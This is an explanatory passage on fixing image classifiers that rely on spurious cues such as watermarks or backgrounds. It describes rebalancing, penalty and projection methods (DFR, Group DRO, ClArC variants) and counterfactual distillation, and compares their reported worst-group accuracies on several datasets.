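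*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* includes a network trained to tell dark squares from bright ones, with background brightness as the cue. The network scored 97.5% on the validation images, but its worst-group accuracy on a balanced test set was 1.8%. Its worst-group accuracy on the training images was 100% because it had memorised the few exceptions, so checking the groups there would not have revealed the problem.

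To calculate either group score, the merchant needs to know the tray colour in every test photograph. He can easily record it when he takes the photographs, along with the camera, the laboratory and anything else that might turn out to be a cue.

### Editing or rebalancing the data

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* describes several ways to change the training data. The simplest is to delete every image that contains the cue, but those images may also show things the classifier needs to learn. If most images contain the cue, the developer can instead delete the images without it.

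Another option is to add the cue to the other classes so that it no longer predicts the label. For the horse photographs, this would mean pasting the copyright tag onto about a fifth of the photographs in every other class. Adding a cue is often easier than removing one, since an opaque watermark destroys the pixels underneath it. To add the cue numerically, a method called A-ClArC calculates the average difference between images with and without the cue in one class, adds that difference to some images of the other class, and continues training.

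Developers can also rebalance the groups without editing any images. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using an equal number of images from each group. It assumes the network already detects the intended feature but gives it too little weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) keeps all the images and gives more weight in training to the groups with the largest errors.

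### Penalising reliance on the cue

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors. Ross and others added a penalty to the loss for relying on parts of the image that a person has marked as irrelevant. If the penalty is large enough, using a copyright tag raises the loss more than it reduces it. This method suits a tag in a corner, but not blur or a colour cast, which affects the same pixels as the object.

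A method called RR-ClArC applies a penalty inside the network instead. An internal layer represents each image as a list of numbers, its activations. Within one class, the developer subtracts the average activations of images without the cue from those of images with it. The result is a direction, *v*, in which the cue moves the activations. The new loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \left( \nabla_a f \cdot v \right)^2$$

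where the first term is the ordinary loss, the bracket measures how much the class score *f* changes when the activations *a* move in the cue's direction, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the score changes by 3 for each unit of movement and λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.9. Reducing the change to 1 cuts the penalty to 0.1.

The images used to find the direction must all come from the same class. If the developer compared tagged horses with untagged dogs, the direction would include the difference between horses and dogs, and the penalty would discourage the network from using that difference.

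### Removing the cue's direction from the activations

P-ClArC, introduced in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, uses the same direction but removes it from the activations. It inserts an extra step after the chosen layer:

$$a' = a - \left( v \cdot (a - z) \right) v$$

Here *v* has length 1, and *z* is the average activation of images without the cue. Suppose the tag's direction is (1, 0) and *z* is (1, 2). A tagged horse with activations (6, 4) becomes (1, 4), while an untagged horse with activations (1, 3) stays the same. All images now have the same value in the tag's direction, so later layers can't use that direction to tell them apart. If the cue occurred in only one class, the network may not need retraining.

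The method can also remove useful information, because it changes the activations for every image and the cue's direction may overlap with an intended feature's direction. Suppose the estimated direction is (0.6, 0.8), *z* is (0, 0), and the horse's shape produces activations of (0, 5). The extra step turns these into (−2.4, 1.8), which shortens the shape signal from 5 to 3.

The step also applies to every class, so removing the direction for water might stop a network from recognising boats by their surroundings but would make lakes harder to recognise. The penalty in RR-ClArC can apply to only some classes.

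### Generating counterexamples

Bender and colleagues add the missing kinds of image to the training set by generating them. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), does not require anyone to name the cue in advance:

1. An image generator alters each image realistically until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher, who can be a person or another model, compares the two images and decides whether the true class has changed.
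3. If the class has not changed, the program adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the classifier and can repeat the process.

Suppose a classifier associates blond hair with women. To change its answer for a blond woman, the generator may make her look like a man without changing her hair. The teacher still labels the picture "blond", so the training set gains a picture of a blond man, the kind it lacked.

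Feedback accuracy, the share of alterations that really change the class, helps the developer choose which version of the classifier to keep. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading if the held-out images had the same cue.

CFKD can work even if the cue matches the class label in every training image. In that case, the group-based methods have nothing to rebalance, and the ClArC methods need at least one class that has images both with and without the cue.

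The method also improved classifiers when the suspected cue did not predict the label in the training data. Bender and colleagues infer that it had corrected for other, unknown cues. So a better score after repair does not by itself confirm that the classifier relied on the suspected cue. An improvement mainly in the groups where the cue contradicts the label is stronger evidence.

The altered images are a further check on the repair. Before it, the generator changed the classifiers' predictions by altering backgrounds, copyright tags, make-up or the size of ovarian follicles. In the examples shown from after the repair, it had to alter the squares, facial expressions, hair colour or the cells inside the follicles instead.

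### Five repair methods on the same classifiers

The April 2026 reproducibility study compared DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD on the nine datasets from its test of SpRAy. The cue was strongly linked to both classes in the symmetric versions and to only one class in the asymmetric versions. Each dataset except the larger follicle collection had 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing between settings. The rarest groups had eight training and two validation images.

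For each of the nine datasets, the researchers trained one small network from random weights, then applied every method to that network. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on new images, with correct group labels supplied to the first four methods. The bottom two rows are averages calculated from the published scores.

| Images and cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
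|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background (symmetric) | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Squares, background (asymmetric) | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Smiles, watermark (symmetric) | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Smiles, watermark (asymmetric) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 65.4 | 84.4 |
| Blond hair, gender (symmetric) | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
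| Blond hair, gender (asymmetric) | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Tissue, hospital colour (symmetric) | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Tissue, hospital colour (asymmetric) | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Follicles, size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | 35.8 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 60.5 | 63.4 |
| Mean average group accuracy | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

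All five methods helped on average, which suggests that the unbalanced data caused much of the problem. But the repairs were often incomplete. Even the best method's worst-group accuracy was only 51.2% on symmetric smiles and 55.8% on blond hair, and guessing between two classes would score 50%.

The researchers ranked CFKD first because it had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. Its lead over RR-ClArC was smaller for worst-group accuracy, where CFKD came first on four datasets and RR-ClArC on three. On the asymmetric tissue images, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy by about 6 points. The researchers could not find out why, partly because judging the altered tissue images requires expert knowledge.

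P-ClArC and Group DRO produced smaller gains but raised average group accuracy on all nine datasets. P-ClArC typically needed only a minute or two of further training.

The comparison put DFR at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend retraining the last layer on images that the network has not already used, but the researchers had no such images available. On eight of the datasets, DFR therefore used only 32 images, most or all of which the network had already memorised, so there was hardly any error left to correct. On the follicle dataset, DFR had 372 images, 93 from each group, and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. DFR achieved the best worst-group accuracy on that dataset.

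The follicles also had a weaker link with their cue, so the larger sample may not fully explain the result. Still, the result suggests that collecting about a hundred real exceptions can make a simple repair method competitive. A developer planning a new dataset should collect enough exceptions both to train repaired classifiers and to choose between them. If a group has only two validation images, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a lucky guess can decide which classifier the developer keeps.

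Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, who carried out the 2026 study, had also worked on the 2025 paper, so the study is not an independent check of CFKD. The CFKD scores that appear in both are the same, but some other scores differ. DFR's average group accuracy on the follicles is 73.3% in the 2025 paper, over 10 points behind CFKD, but 82.7% in the 2026 study, about 1 point behind.

### Who labels the groups?

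DFR, Group DRO and the ClArC methods all require someone to identify the cue and label which images contain it. DFR needs labels for the images in its balanced set, Group DRO for every training and validation image, and the ClArC methods for a representative sample.

The researchers repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which were usable for only some of the datasets, and the repairs were usually weaker. RR-ClArC's average group accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. On the symmetric squares it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, although SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the correct ones. Differences this large suggest that chance in choosing the settings affected the results.

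CFKD did not use group labels, but its teacher in this study was a network trained on a balanced version of the same data, in which the cue did not predict the label. A developer who had that data could train a new classifier on it instead. In practice, the teacher would usually have to be a person. The program made four altered images for every training and validation image, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000, so the person could have to judge more images than the dataset contains.

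Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher, but only on the squares and with a weaker cue than in their main comparison. The person's answers improved the classifier, though less than answers from the model trained on unbiased data. In a control with random answers, the classifier did no better than guessing, which shows that the improvement came from the teacher's judgements and not just from having more images.

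The quality of the image generator also matters. With the generator that Bender and colleagues preferred, average group accuracy on the symmetric squares rose from 51.1% to 94.5%. With two of the three alternatives, accuracy on the squares did not improve, and two of the three lowered accuracy on tissue images.

CFKD also improved classifiers built on UNI, a large pretrained model for tissue images. Average group accuracy rose from 70.6% to 75.2% when only a new last layer was trained, and from 67.9% to 70.6% when the model was fine-tuned. The small network trained from scratch improved much more, from 55.3% to 78.7%, and had the highest final accuracy of the three. In this test, starting from a large model reduced the initial problem but did not make it easier to repair.

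### Removing watermarks from the training images

In the test with watermarked 6s, published in October 2026, Schnake and colleagues tried to repair the data itself, so that any classifier trained on it later would also avoid the cue. They made three versions of a dataset of 5,000 digit images, each with a different watermark: a horizontal stripe in a fixed place, a dotted line whose position varied, and a small signature in the bottom right corner.

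They ranked the 400 elements of their learned dictionary by how much each element's relevance overlapped with the watermark, then subtracted the highest-ranked elements from the training images. They then tested networks on images where the watermark was equally likely to appear on any digit.

The networks trained on the cleaned data performed almost as well as those trained on data that had never had watermarks. The gap was 0.7 percentage points for the stripe, zero for the dotted line and 0.2 for the signature. To get these results, the researchers removed about 11, 23 and 4 dictionary elements respectively. Deleting individual pixels ranked by LRP required removing a larger share of the image description and worked less well. Four other methods, which removed square patches or wave patterns, could not improve on the original network for the stripe or dotted line.

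Removing the watermarks restored nearly all the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that they caused the original errors. It is weaker evidence about how the method would work in practice, because the researchers used a mask showing exactly where the watermark was and reported the best result over many amounts of removal, judged on the test images. A developer who didn't know what the cue was would have neither the mask nor those test results to choose how much to remove.

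The descriptions of the training also conflict. The main text says the researchers trained networks from scratch, but the supplement says they fine-tuned the original networks on cleaned images from the test set. If the final test used the same digits, the networks had already seen them and the scores may be too high. The test had only 500 digits, so a difference of 0.2 points is about one image.

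### When a repair leaves another cue or removes useful context

Removing a watermark can leave new marks on the image. In the test with digits, deleting pixels or patches left grey areas with sharp edges, and the methods based on wave patterns distorted the whole image. Schnake and colleagues found noisy relevance maps after some of these repairs and suggest that the networks had begun to respond to the distortions, though these maps are the only evidence for this.

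The risk is greatest if the developer cleans only one class. A grey patch found only on horse photographs would predict "horse" as well as the copyright tag did. Putting the same patch in the same place on every photograph would avoid this, though it would also cover parts of some objects. A developer who keeps the original files can try another method if the first leaves traces.

A classifier may also start relying on another cue that was already in the data. If the tags were removed from the horse photographs, many would still contain hurdles. In the symmetric tissue dataset, the black bar that SpRAy found appeared in only one class, so a repair aimed at the hospitals' colours would leave the bar as a possible cue. Bender and colleagues designed CFKD to correct several cues at once by making different alterations to the same image. However, each dataset in their tests had only one known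 cue, so the tests do not show how well CFKD handles several.

Repairs can also make a classifier worse at cases it used to get right. Group DRO improved results for the rare squares but made the network less confident, and sometimes less accurate, on common ones. When DFR used SpRAy's labels for the asymmetric squares, one of the common groups became the worst-classified. A repair can also remove helpful context. If a boat classifier will only receive photographs taken at sea, making it ignore water could lower its accuracy for no benefit.

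When software creates the cue, the developer has to change the processing for every image and then retrain. If the padding around the aeroplane photographs were filled with a random colour, a network could learn only the photograph's shape from it. The network could still use the sky inside the photograph, so the developer would also need pictures of empty sky and of aeroplanes on the ground.
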